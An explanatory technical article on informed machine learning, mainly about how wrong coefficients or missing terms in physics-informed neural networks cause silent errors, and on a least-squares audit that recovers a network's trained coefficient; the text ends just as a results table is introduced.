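# What happens when domain knowledge built into a learned system is wrong

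## How knowledge is built into learned systems, and how it can be wrong

Informed machine learning combines training data with knowledge people had before training began. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Informed Machine Learning* to give a scattered set of methods one name. The knowledge can be an equation from physics, a logical rule, a symmetry, a graph of how things relate, or the output of a simulator. It helps most where data are scarce or noisy. Machines that rarely break down, for instance, leave few records of failure to learn from. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies that added physics to models of machine wear and failure. The studies consistently reported better predictions than conventional methods, but the reviewers found too little evidence for some of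 the other claimed benefits.

Those gains depend on the knowledge being right, or nearly right. Two terms help describe what happens when it isn't. *Built-in structure* is any part of a learned system that people fix in advance and training cannot change. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the built-in structure and either the world or the data the system is given.

A toy problem shows much of what can go wrong. Suppose a quantity y follows the rule y = 1 + 2x. An engineer measures it at x = 1, 2 and 3 and gets 3, 5 and 7. The engineer wrongly believes that y is proportional to x, which would make its graph a straight line through the origin, y = ax, so only the slope a remains to be learned.

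### Four places for knowledge

The most common place is the training loss. A network trains by adjusting its internal weights to lower a number, the loss, which normally measures how far its outputs lie from the recorded answers. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general recipe for adding knowledge as a sum:

loss = λ₁ × (error on recorded answers) + λ₂ × (penalty on complexity) + λ₃ × (violation of the known equations)

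The λs set how much each part counts. The best-known example is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), a network trained to make a given differential equation hold at many sampled points. Knowledge in the loss is a *soft constraint*, meaning that the system can violate it, but doing so increases the loss. *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that such a penalty does not guarantee that the law holds everywhere, during training or afterwards. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) adds that small violations can compound over a long forecast until the prediction is physically absurd. In the toy problem, the engineer would fit a general line y = b + ax and add a penalty λb² for missing the origin.

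Knowledge can also sit in the architecture, where it becomes a *hard constraint*: the system satisfies it whatever it learns. *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) uses a unit that keeps an account of stored water. The next value of the store equals the present value plus inflow, minus outflow and losses, so no setting of the weights can create water. *Reliability-Aware Hard–Soft Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Robust Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for another case, a quantity with a known value on a boundary, such as the temperature of a wall:

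output = h(x) + m(x) · v(x)

Here v is the network, h equals the known value on the wall, and m is zero there. The network therefore contributes nothing at the wall, and the output there equals the known value whatever the weights are. If the engineer has the wall temperature wrong, the formula enforces the wrong temperature just as strictly. A simpler example is the line y = ax, which passes through the origin for every value of a.

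A *hybrid model* combines hand-written equations with a trained network. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) describes an oscillator whose equation of motion contains ordinary stiffness and damping terms, plus an unknown function for the rest of the restoring force, which a network can represent. The hand-written terms in a hybrid don't fit neatly into the categories of hard or soft constraints. They look like hard constraints because training cannot delete them, but the network may be able to cancel them, in which case they constrain nothing. A simple example is y = ax + g(x), where g is a network.

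The last place is a filter on the network's outputs. It can discard a prediction that conflicts with a known limit, or move it to the nearest permitted value. In robotics, a *safety filter* is a module that changes a controller's action whenever a model predicts that the action would break a limit. Such a filter is also a hard constraint. Suppose a filter caps every output at 2.5x. If a network that has learned the true rule correctly outputs 3 at x = 1, the filter lowers the answer to 2.5. At x = 10 the cap is 25, so the filter leaves a wrong answer of 24 unchanged.

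(People also put knowledge into the training data, by adding simulated examples. That leaves the network free to represent any function it could represent before, so it is not built-in structure in the sense used here.)

Engineers choose among these places partly by how much they trust the knowledge. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026), a review, warns that an overly rigid architecture may enforce an incorrect physical structure, and recommends hard-coding only trusted principles while leaving uncertain parts learnable. The advice is sensible, but engineers can follow it only if they know which of their principles are doubtful.

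### Kinds of error

In *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, Smyl (2025) divides simulation error into structural error, error from wrong parameters and error from approximate computation. A somewhat different list is more useful for knowledge built into a learned system.

An equation built into a learned system can be right except for the value of a constant. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports on networks that were given a Reynolds number (the ratio of inertia to viscosity) of 150 for a fluid flow where the correct value was 100. The networks produced flows that matched the incorrect value.

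A built-in equation can have **a wrong or missing term**. The toy line, for example, lacks the constant 1. In *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability*, Browning, Flegg and Murphy (2025) simulated cells multiplying in a dish under the law du/dt = ru(1 − (u/K)²), where u is the density of cells, K the density at which growth stops and r the growth rate. They then fitted the standard logistic law, which has u/K in place of its square. The curves fitted the data extremely well, but the estimate of r changed with the starting number of cells. A biologist comparing two dishes with different starting numbers would have inferred a physiological difference between identical cells.

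Built-in knowledge can have the **wrong structure**, meaning that it misrepresents how the parts of a system relate. It may assume a symmetry that the task lacks, a wiring diagram that joins the wrong components, or one process where there are several. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) describes structural assumptions carried over from physics to data on 23 countries. These included continuity, which crises and policy shocks break. For some countries, predictions improved when the penalty enforcing the assumptions was removed.

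A law built into a network can be true and still cause errors if the data do not obey it. Over long periods, the water that runs off a catchment should equal the water that leaves through its river, if none escapes on the way. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compared the two amounts and found that they do not fully match. Possible reasons are evaporation from rivers, seepage back into the ground and human use. Mass is still conserved, but the records leave out some of the water, so a network that must conserve mass on these records has to misstate some flow.

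Built-in rules can be incomplete because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. A warehouse robot may have correct rules for people, shelves and other robots, but none for a spilled liquid. Testing the rules on only those three cases will not reveal the gap.

Some errors of these kinds are too small to matter. In *Minimax Rates for imperfect Physics-Informed Regression*, Doumèche (2026) compared learning with an imperfect differential equation against learning that assumes only a smooth answer. For every linear differential equation and some nonlinear ones, if the modelling error is above a certain threshold, the equation cannot improve the rate at which predictions get better with more data. Below that threshold, the gain depends on the type of equation. For some classes it grows steadily as the error shrinks, until an exact equation makes a problem about as easy as one with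 one fewer dimension, such as two instead of three.

### Error that stays

In the toy problem, the engineer picks the slope by least squares, the value of a that makes the sum of squared misses smallest. The sum is

(3 − a)² + (5 − 2a)² + (7 − 3a)² = 14a² − 68a + 83

and it is lowest at a = 34/14, about 2.43. The resulting line misses the measurements by 0.57, 0.14 and −0.29, which in a noisy experiment might pass without comment. At x = 10 it predicts 24.3, where the truth is 21.

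Taking more measurements at the same points does not correct the slope. In general, the fitted slope is 2 + Σx/Σx², where 2 is the true slope and the second term comes from the missing constant. Repeating every measurement a hundred times multiplies both sums by a hundred, so their ratio stays the same and only the error bar shrinks. If each measurement carries noise with a known standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of a is 0.13 after three measurements and 0.013 after three hundred. The true slope is about three standard errors from the estimate at first and about thirty-two at the end.

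The econometrician Halbert White gave the general theory in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). He showed that, under certain conditions, an estimate from a wrong family of models still converges to the member of that family closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's probability. With normal noise of equal spread, the closest line is the one with the smallest squared gap from the true line, so for measurements at 1, 2 and 3 the closest line through the origin has slope 2.43. The usual formula for error bars also assumes a correct model (Stanford University, *MLE under model misspecification*, lecture notes, 2016). The "sandwich" estimator corrects the width of the error bars, but they still centre on 2.43.

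A soft constraint, by contrast, produces a compromise between the data and the false belief. Fitting the general line y = b + ax to the three measurements with a penalty of b² (λ = 1) gives b = 0.3 and a = 2.3. With a hundred times as much data and the same penalty, b rises to 0.98 and a falls to 2.01, close to the true values. More data helps in this way only if the data term in the loss grows relative to the penalty as measurements are added. In many PINNs each term of the loss is an average, so extra data leaves the compromise unchanged.

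The same thing happens with physical models. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a talk that draws on a 2014 paper with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir, considers a machine that turns effort x into work y. The engineer's model is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. Friction makes the real output fall a little short, y = 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fits that ignore the friction give these values of β, with the uncertainty in brackets:

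| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With unlimited data, the uncertainty is zero but every value is wrong. The columns also differ because the best fit of a wrong model depends on where the measurements are taken. Similarly, fitting the toy line to measurements at x = 4, 5 and 6 instead gives a slope of 2.19.

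When an equation built into a model is wrong, estimates fitted to different parts of the data can disagree, which is one of the few traces such an error leaves. In *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, Fock (2026) turned this disagreement into a test. He simulated a sensor that reads several heat-diffusion processes at once and fitted a model with a single diffusion rate. The fitted rate was 30% off. When the data carried 7% noise, the prediction error was smaller than the noise, so checking predictions alone would not have revealed the error. But refitting the model to successive quarters of the recording moved the rate by 27%, whereas under a correct equation the refits should agree apart from noise. Fock warns that passing the test does not prove the equation correct, since some errors leave the estimate steady.

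### Error that is compensated

If the engineer adds a flexible correction, y = ax + g(x), and trains both parts together, the model fits the measured points perfectly for any a, because g can take the form 1 + (2 − a)x. With a = 5 the network learns 1 − 3x, and with a = −40 it learns 1 + 42x. The fitted value of a is therefore meaningless. This is *compensation*, in which the trained part offsets an error in the built-in structure so that predictions stay good.

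A hybrid model can represent a quantity's rate of change as a known term with adjustable parameters plus an unknown function of that quantity, learned by a network. Loman and colleagues proved that the unknown function can compensate for any change in the parameters, so even perfect data cannot separate it from the known term. They conclude that such a model contributes no mechanistic knowledge, because fitting it is equivalent to fitting a network with no physics in it.

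Statisticians met the problem earlier, when they tried to correct the overconfidence shown in the table above. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed treating each observation as the sum of the simulator's output, a *model discrepancy* δ(x) and noise, and estimating δ along with the simulator's parameters. They applied the method to data from a nuclear radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. On O'Hagan's machine, adding a discrepancy term greatly widens the range of plausible efficiencies, and extra data no longer make the estimate worse, but the range still does not include 0.65. Predictions between the measured points become good and improve with more data. Far outside those points, the data contain no information about δ, so the forecast depends on the simulator. In the toy problem, if the correction fades to zero away from the data, the prediction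 at x = 10 is 10a, which is 50 if a was estimated as 5.

*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that the Kennedy–O'Hagan method is still widely regarded as a gold standard for prediction within the range of the data. But it has serious drawbacks for finding true parameter values, because the answer can depend on what the analyst assumed about the discrepancy term δ, no matter how much data is collected.

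Limiting what the correction can do restores some meaning. If the engineer restricts g to a constant, least squares returns the true values, a = 2 and g = 1. For the machine, O'Hagan suggests requiring that δ be zero at x = 0 and increasingly negative after that, as friction would make it. Loman and colleagues found a case where the equations themselves impose the limit. Two substances activate each other and decay at the same rate, and the unknown function depends on the first substance while the decay term beside it depends on the second. The function then cannot imitate the decay, and measurements of the second substance alone determine both. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) reports that adding a network to a mechanistic model sometimes barely affects whether the model's parameters can be recovered. So compensation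 is not inevitable in a hybrid. But the limits that prevent it are also built-in structure, and an engineer can get them wrong. If the true curve had bent, a constant correction would have left the slope biased again.

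## A wrong coefficient in a physics-informed network

A coefficient is a number that sets the strength of one term in an equation, as viscosity does for the friction inside a fluid. Engineers often copy a PINN's coefficients from a configuration file, an earlier simulation or a colleague, and a copied number can be out of date or in the wrong units. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* lists applications including monitoring hydraulic machinery, reconstructing the flow through a turbine and modelling the hearts of individual patients.

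### How the network is trained

Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid moving along a line, is a standard test case:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x² = 0

Here u is the velocity at position x and time t, and ν is the viscosity. The middle term steepens waves and the last one smooths them. A PINN for this equation takes x and t as inputs and outputs a velocity û. Software can differentiate the network exactly, so the engineer can put û into the left side of the equation at any point and compute the residual, which is how far the result is from zero.

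The loss used by McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, adds three averages:

loss = (1/Nᵣ) Σ (residual)² + (1/N_b) Σ (û − g)² + (1/N₀) Σ (û − u₀)²

The first sum runs over Nᵣ points inside the region, the second over N_b points on its edges, where the velocity has a known value g, and the third over N₀ points at the starting time, where the velocity is u₀. A typical run for Burgers' equation uses 2,540 interior points, 80 on the edges and 160 at the start. Training begins with Adam, an optimiser that takes many small steps to reduce the loss. It often ends with L-BFGS, which uses the curvature of the loss to get closer to a minimum.

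The viscosity ν appears only in the first sum. For any positive ν, the equation has a solution that fits the edge and starting values, so a perfect network would bring the loss to zero even if the engineer entered the wrong value. In the toy problem, a soft constraint led to a compromise between the data and a false belief. Here there are no measurements from inside the region to counteract the false belief.

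Adding measurements to the loss changes this. *On the Role of Consistency Between Physics and Data* (2026) describes a "consistency barrier", a lower limit on the loss when the equation and the data disagree. But the limit may be too low to notice, as in Fock's heat-sensor test, where predictions stayed good despite a wrong diffusion rate.

### Training failures with the correct equation

PINNs can also end up with a low loss and a wrong answer when every number in the equation is right. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (2021), Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues trained PINNs on the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, whose solution is the starting wave moving at speed β. The error was about 1% at β = 10 but about 90% at β = 30. The network could represent the answer, since the error at β = 30 fell to 2% when the researchers trained it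 at a low speed first and raised β in stages. They concluded that the equation penalty makes the loss hard to minimise.

Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, ran the same problem from 2,000 random initial settings, and every run failed. When they switched a failed network from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic and continued training, the error dropped steeply. They argued that low precision makes the optimiser's stopping test trigger too early. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, found that higher precision was not enough. With only 144 interior points, a 64-bit network still failed on the wave equation, although earlier 64-bit runs with 10,201 points had succeeded. The failed networks satisfied the equation at the sampled points but violated it between them. Penalising steep changes in the residual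 fixed the problem.

An engineer can detect overfitting by computing the network's residual at points not used in training, and can correct it with better training. The same check does not reveal a wrong coefficient, because a well-trained network satisfies the wrong equation at those points too. Further training brings the network closer to the wrong solution.

Even with a correct equation, choosing the network with the lowest residual can be a mistake. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, compared pairs of networks on problems that involve an auxiliary quantity, such as v, defined as the slope of u. One network in each pair computed v as the slope of u. The other produced v as a separate output, with a small penalty for any mismatch, so training could lower the equation's residual by letting v differ from the slope. In 53 of 64 pairs, the network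 that broke the definition had the lower residual.

### Wrong coefficients in three equations

In June 2026 McShannon and Dietrich tested the effect of a wrong coefficient. They trained networks with the correct value, then with values 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% too high, and, for two of the equations, also 200% too high. They called this "parameter poisoning", though typing the wrong value by accident would have the same effect as changing it deliberately.

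Besides Burgers' equation, they used a convection–diffusion equation, which describes how a substance spreads out as a current carries it along. Its coefficient D sets how fast the substance spreads. They also used the Navier–Stokes equations for a lid-driven cavity, a square box of fluid whose sliding lid drags the fluid around. The coefficient there was the Reynolds number, with correct values of 100 and 400.

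They measured the difference between two solutions as a fraction of the size of the correct network's solution. On this scale, a network that predicted no motion at all would be 100% different. These are the results of doubling each coefficient:

| Problem | Loss, correct coefficient | Loss, doubled coefficient | Difference between solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 0.011 | 0.0007 | 4.8% |
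| Cavity, Reynolds number 100 | 0.0033 | 0.0080 | 42% |
| Cavity, Reynolds number 400 | 0.0088 | 0.0071 | 71% |
| Convection–diffusion | 0.000006 | 0.000021 | 26% |

The most worrying case is the cavity at Reynolds number 400. The network trained at 800 had a lower loss than the correct one, so an engineer comparing losses would have preferred it, but its flow was 71% different. At Reynolds number 100, a search for the worst case found that training at 40 gave a loss of 0.004, which is close to normal, and a flow 128% different from the correct network's, further off than a prediction of still fluid would have been.

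The results for small changes are harder to interpret. At Reynolds number 400, an increase of 5% gave an average difference of 32%, but an increase of 10% gave only 26%, with wide variation between runs. At Reynolds number 100, a single network trained at 90 differed by 62.5%, while one trained at 110 differed by 9%. McShannon and Dietrich suggest that at Reynolds number 400 small changes may land near points where the flow can settle into different patterns. Randomness in training probably explains much of this irregularity. In later tests, correct cavity networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave results 18% apart on average, which is a large share of the differences for small changes but well below 71%.

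Burgers' equation was far less sensitive. Even tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%. In this problem, viscosity matters mainly in a narrow front, where it sets the steepness. A higher viscosity makes the front smoother and easier for a network to fit, so the loss fell from 0.011 to 0.0001. The paper reports no silent failures for Burgers' equation, but the tripled viscosity meets its definition of one, which is a loss below 0.01 with a difference above 5%.

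### Six checks that failed

McShannon and Dietrich then looked for ways to spot a wrong coefficient without knowing the true solution. They tried six checks, mostly on the cavity, and none was reliable.

Recomputing the residual with the documented coefficient gave a partial signal that the coefficient was wrong. When a network's documented Reynolds number was 100 but it had been trained at a different one, its residual was 3.3 times that of a correct network. But an engineer who has only the suspect network doesn't know what a normal residual would be. The signal also weakens at higher Reynolds numbers, where training results vary more.

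Checking for an unusually high training loss has the same drawback. With the wrong coefficient, the loss was 2.7 times the normal level at Reynolds number 100 but below normal at 400. At 100, 38% of the networks with the correct coefficient had losses above 0.01, the warning threshold the researchers had chosen.

Engineers sometimes train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Three networks with the same wrong coefficient disagreed with each other by 0.470 but differed from the correct network by only 0.175. Their disagreement therefore came from the randomness of training. Even without that randomness, the check would have failed because all three networks shared the error.

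The researchers also trained a group of networks with the coefficient set 2, 5 and 10% above and below the documented value, and compared the suspect network with the group. It differed from the group only 0.44 to 0.81 times as much as the members differed from one another. Again, the variation between training runs was larger than the effect of the wrong coefficient.

Another test measured how well the flow conserved volume, as an incompressible fluid must. The networks with the wrong coefficient conserved volume less accurately than the correct ones at Reynolds numbers of 100 and 150, and more accurately at 400 and 800. The law of volume conservation does not include the Reynolds number, so a flow with the wrong number can obey it just as well.

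The last check kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for the coefficient that best matched the network's output. The result depended on the starting guess, because the loss changed too little with the coefficient for gradient descent to move far from that guess.

A simple search worked where gradient descent had failed. McShannon and Dietrich computed a trained network's residual at 31 different Reynolds numbers, without retraining it, and found where it was smallest. The minimum lay between 100 and 105 for correct networks, and between 145 and 155 for networks trained at 150 but documented as 100. The search also recovered the training values for the other two equations.

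### Recovering the coefficient from the network

In October 2026 the same two researchers replaced the search with a formula. As *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* explains, the residual at each point can be written as A − νB, where B is the quantity that the coefficient multiplies and A is everything else. For Burgers' equation, A is ∂û/∂t + û ∂û/∂x and B is ∂²û/∂x². Both come from the trained network, so they are known numbers at every point. Only ν is unknown, and least squares can find it, as it found the slope in the toy problem. The sum to minimise is:

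Σ(A − νB)² = ΣA² − 2ν ΣAB + ν² ΣB²

As a function of ν this is a parabola with a single lowest point. Its slope is −2ΣAB + 2νΣB², which is zero when

ν̂ = ΣAB / ΣB²

In vector notation this is AᵀB/BᵀB. The calculation takes one evaluation of the network, with no retraining and no reference solution.

Suppose the documents give the viscosity as 0.10, but someone trained the network with 0.15. Three invented points show how the audit works:

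| Point | A | B | Residual at 0.10 | Residual at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −0.59 | −4 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 4 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The training loss uses the last column, where the residuals are tiny, so training appears to have gone well. The products AB are 0.64, 2.36 and 2.36, which sum to 5.36, and the squares of B sum to 36. The estimate is 5.36/36, or 0.149, which is close to the value used in training and 49% above the documented one.

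The estimate differs slightly from 0.15 because the network does not satisfy its equation exactly. If r is the residual at the training value, the error of the estimate is Σ(rB)/ΣB², which here is −0.04/36, or about −0.001. Large residuals that are unrelated to B have little effect on the estimate, because their products with B tend to cancel. Residuals that rise and fall with B shift the estimate, because they look the same as a change in the coefficient.

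On the cavity, the formula gave Reynolds numbers of 99 to 103 for correct networks and 149 to 152 for networks trained at 150.

### A second look at the losses

The October paper also partly explains why a network trained with the wrong coefficient can have a lower loss. The cavity equations multiply the viscous term by 1/Re, where Re is the Reynolds number. Training at Re = 600 instead of 400 makes that multiplier a third smaller, so the same errors in the viscous term add less to the loss. Comparing the two networks' raw losses is therefore misleading.

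To avoid this problem, *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* uses a *normalized residual*:

ρ = Σ(A − ν̂B)² / ΣA²

The quantity ρ is the share of A's sum of squares that no multiple of B can account for. A network that satisfied the equation exactly for some coefficient would have ρ = 0. In the three-point example, ρ is about 0.0007.

The researchers compared ρ with the raw loss for cavity networks trained at 400 and at 600, with three networks of each:

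| Stage of training | Loss at 400 | Loss at 600 | ρ at 400 | ρ at 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 Adam steps | 0.00750 | 0.00626 | 0.0324 | 0.0346 |
| 50,000 Adam steps | 0.00589 | 0.00515 | 0.0260 | 0.0263 |
| 100,000 Adam steps | 0.00658 | 0.00399 | 0.0246 | 0.0272 |
| after L-BFGS | 0.00025 | 0.00058 | 0.0026 | 0.0112 |

The average raw loss favoured the wrong network until L-BFGS had run, while ρ never did. But the early gaps in ρ are small, and at 25,000 steps the gap is within the variation between runs, so ρ alone would not have identified the wrong network. The smaller multiplier can't fully explain the lower loss, because the boundary terms, which made up 80 to 84% of the total and do not contain the Reynolds number, were lower too.

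These results weaken some of the claims in the June paper. Its abstract reported that networks with the wrong coefficient matched or beat the loss of the correct ones on all three equations. In October the researchers limited this claim to Burgers' equation and the cavity at Reynolds number 400. For convection–diffusion and the cavity at Reynolds number 100, the wrong coefficient raised the loss by factors of up to about four. Even for Burgers' equation, the loss of the correct networks varied between runs by about as much as its average. For the cavity at Reynolds number 400, the wrong networks' advantage disappeared once L-BFGS had finished the training.

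The October paper also shows that the networks had roughly solved the equations they were given. For Burgers' equation, the exact solutions at the correct and wrong viscosities differ by 0.25 to 7.3%, depending on the size of the change, and the networks differed by 0.6 to 8.0%. For convection–diffusion, the exact differences were 1.5 to 35% and the networks' differences were 1.9 to 40%. The harm therefore depends mostly on how sensitive the equation is to its coefficient. An engineer can estimate this sensitivity in advance by solving the equation at two values of the coefficient.

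When an equation's solution is not very sensitive to a coefficient, the effect of a wrong value can be smaller than the variation between training runs. After 20,000 training steps on Burgers' equation, networks trained with a viscosity 50% too high were closer, on average, to networks trained with the correct viscosity than those networks were to one another. An engineer who compared one network with one reference could not have told whether the difference came from a wrong viscosity or an unfavorable initialization.

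### How small an error the audit can catch

The estimate is never exact, so the audit needs a rule for how large a discrepancy counts as a warning. Residuals in Burgers' equation cluster around the steep front, so neighbouring points are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore divided the region into 64 tiles, drew 64 tiles at random with repeats allowed, and recomputed ν̂ from the points in them. They repeated the draw 400 times and used the spread of the results as the standard error. The rule flags a network if ν̂ is more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented value. With normally distributed errors, this would flag 1% of correct networks.

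To test the rule, *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* trained 300 correct networks on Burgers' equation. Half of their viscosity estimates were within 0.167% of the true value, but the worst was off by 3.93%. The rule flagged 3 of these 300 networks. It also flagged every network whose viscosity was wrong by 2% or more, and 9 of 12 networks with errors of 1%.

The false-alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on three cases, and there were only six wrong networks for each size and direction of error. The standard error was also rough at this stage of training, as the estimates for correct networks varied about twice as much as the median standard error suggested. After L-BFGS, the spread of the estimates closely matched the median standard error, and the rule flagged none of 30 correct networks. It then caught 8 of the 12 networks with a 1% error and 11 of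 the 12 with a 2% error.

These figures apply only to Burgers' equation. In general, the estimate is better when the network satisfies its own equation more closely. In the standard cavity problem, the lid's speed drops abruptly to zero at the corners, a jump no smooth network can reproduce, and the recovered coefficient was off by 11.9%. Training six times longer with L-BFGS did not reduce ρ. Making the lid's speed fall off smoothly near the corners reduced the coefficient's error to 0.085%.

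Still, the audit was much more sensitive than a comparison with reference data. The researchers took cavity networks trained at 600 but documented as 400 and compared their velocities with a published benchmark at 17 points along the centre lines. Their errors were only 1.0 to 1.8 times those of correct networks, because the correct networks were themselves 10 to 63% off. The recovered Reynolds numbers separated the two groups completely. (Over the whole box, the wrong and correct flows in these runs differed by 28%. The June experiments gave 56% for the same change with other networks, which shows how much such figures depend on the training set-up.)

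### A wrong number in the documentation

The audit compares the network with its documents. It catches the mistake if the documents list 400 and someone typed 600 into the network. But if an engineer measured the fluid's viscosity incorrectly and entered 600 in both places, the values match and the audit doesn't detect the error.

Engineers who build simulations have long treated verification and validation as separate problems. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as "solving the equations correctly" and validation as "solving the correct equations". The audit helps only with verification, and it checks only the coefficient. The cavity networks with the correct Reynolds number still disagreed with the benchmark.

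Finding a wrong value in the documents requires measurements of the real system, and how well they reveal the error depends on the equation. If tripling the viscosity changes a velocity by only 8%, as with Burgers' equation, rough measurements may not reveal the error. The wrong viscosity then has little effect on velocity predictions, but it could cause larger errors in other calculations that use it.

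The engineer also has to know which coefficient to check, and the residual has to be linear in that coefficient. The formula assumes that the equation has the right terms, so it cannot detect a wrong or missing one.

### A wrong number in the architecture

Sometimes a coefficient appears in the network's architecture as well as its loss. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) used PINNs to look for singularities, solutions of fluid equations whose gradients become infinite in a finite time. In the solutions they studied, the flow keeps its shape as it approaches the singularity, while its scale changes at a rate set by a number λ. Smooth shapes exist only for particular values of λ.

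They built several known properties of the solution into the network, partly through a change of coordinates that maps an infinite line to a finite interval, and partly through an "envelope", a factor that multiplies the output so that it decays at the right rate far from the centre. McShannon and Dietrich copied this design for the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation, a simplified one-dimensional model of fluid flow. In their version, both the coordinates and the envelope depend on λ, whose correct value for the stable solution is about 1.1808.

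In one set of experiments, *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* kept the correct rate in the architecture and changed it in the equation by 0.2 to 5%. The network's solution was a compromise, because the envelope forced one behaviour far from the centre and the equation required another. The formula recovered only about 45% of the change in the rate. But the conflict raised ρ to 8 times its usual value for an error of 0.2% and to about 3,900 times for an error of 5%. All 24 networks had a higher ρ than any of the 30 correct ones.

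When the wrong rate went into both the equation and the architecture, the conflict disappeared. For errors of up to 2%, ρ stayed within the range of correct networks. The formula returned the wrong rate to within 0.11%, but the network's documents would give the same wrong rate, so only someone who already knew the correct value could see the error. With a 5% error, ρ was still only about five times its typical value for correct networks, so the network closely approximated a smooth solution, although mathematicians expect none to exist at that rate.

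Wang and colleagues had stronger protection against this mistake. They retrained at other values of λ to test how far it could change before the solution got worse, and they trained far more precisely, reaching residuals of around 10⁻¹³ for this equation. They also analysed each solution's stability and found that, as expected, the nth unstable solution in a family had exactly n directions in which a small push makes it depart from the blow-up. McShannon and Dietrich did not train to that precision, so it is unknown whether doing so would have revealed their 2% errors.

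Musah found another error that checks on a single trained network could not expose. He simulated a swirling flow and added a term to the PINN that pulled the vortices towards four places chosen in advance. The result passed every check, including the boundary values and an integral that must be zero for any valid flow. He then removed the force that drove the flow and trained the network again. The total squared rotation, a standard measure of how much a fluid swirls, fell only from 0.601 to 0.569, so about 95% of the swirling had come from the added term.

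## A wrong or missing term in the equation

An engineer who doubts a coefficient can fit it to measurements during training, along with the network's weights. This fails when the equation has the wrong form, because no value of the coefficient makes the equation correct.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent representation learning based model correction and uncertainty quantification for PDEs*, give a small example. A quantity u starts at zero and changes according to

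du/dt = f(t) + 1.5u(1 − u)

Here f(t) is an outside push that varies with time. The last term, the reaction, is growth that slows as u approaches 1. The researchers deliberately replaced the reaction with λcos(u) and fitted λ during training. To match the true reaction, λ would have to be 0 when u is 0, because the reaction is 0 there but the cosine is 1. It would have to be about 0.24 when u is 0.2 and about 0.39 when u is 0.4. The fitted value was 0.237, which is too high at the start and too low later.

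A network that has only the equation and the starting value will solve the wrong equation without any sign of trouble, just as it does with a wrong coefficient. Once the loss includes measurements, the equation and the data pull the network toward different answers. In *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification*, Ma, Boullé and colleagues (2026) say that the wrong equation biases the answer and that the two parts of the loss can push the weights in opposite directions, which slows training or traps it at a poor answer.

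### When no solution fits both

Most evidence that PINNs can combine equations with data comes from problems where some solution fits both, according to Cowen-Breen, Wang and colleagues (2024) in the ICML workshop paper *Euler operators for mis-specified physics-informed neural networks*. With real data, they add, it is often hard to know whether such a solution exists. Noise alone can rule one out, even if the equation is correct.

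Their approach is to replace the impossible problem with a solvable one. Suppose an engineer believes that u is constant, so that du/dx = 0, but the data follow cos(x) between x = 0 and x = π. No function is both constant and equal to cos(x). A network can still minimise the loss

∫(u − cos x)² dx + γ ∫(du/dx)² dx

where γ sets the weight of the equation. A standard result in calculus, the Euler–Lagrange equation, gives the condition that the best compromise must meet. Here it is u − γ d²u/dx² = cos x, and the solution is u = cos(x)/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, the network reproduces half of the real variation, and with γ = 9 only a tenth. Cowen-Breen and colleagues used equations of this kind to build a diagnostic for misspecified problems and to prove limits on a PINN's error when the problem is misspecified.

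The result therefore depends on γ, which the engineer chooses. In *Clustering Behaviour of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Iwasaki and Lai (2022) trained networks with a range of γ values on an idealised ice shelf to see how the choice affected the networks' estimates of the ice's hardness.

### A second network for the missing term

In *Correcting model misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2023), Zou, Meng and Karniadakis proposed adding a second network to learn what the equation leaves out. Zhou and colleagues describe the method as follows. If the engineer's equation is Ñ[u] = f, where Ñ stands for all the operations on u, the *discrepancy* is

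s = f − Ñ[u]

One network represents u and another represents s, and both train on the same loss. Zhou and colleagues tested a variant in which the two networks share an internal representation and output uncertainty estimates. In the example above, they kept the wrong reaction term fixed at 0.2cos(u) and let the second network learn the rest.

The models trained on 80 exact measurements of u and f, then on 40 noisy ones. The last column of the table shows the result of solving the equation again from the starting value, using the learned reaction and push.

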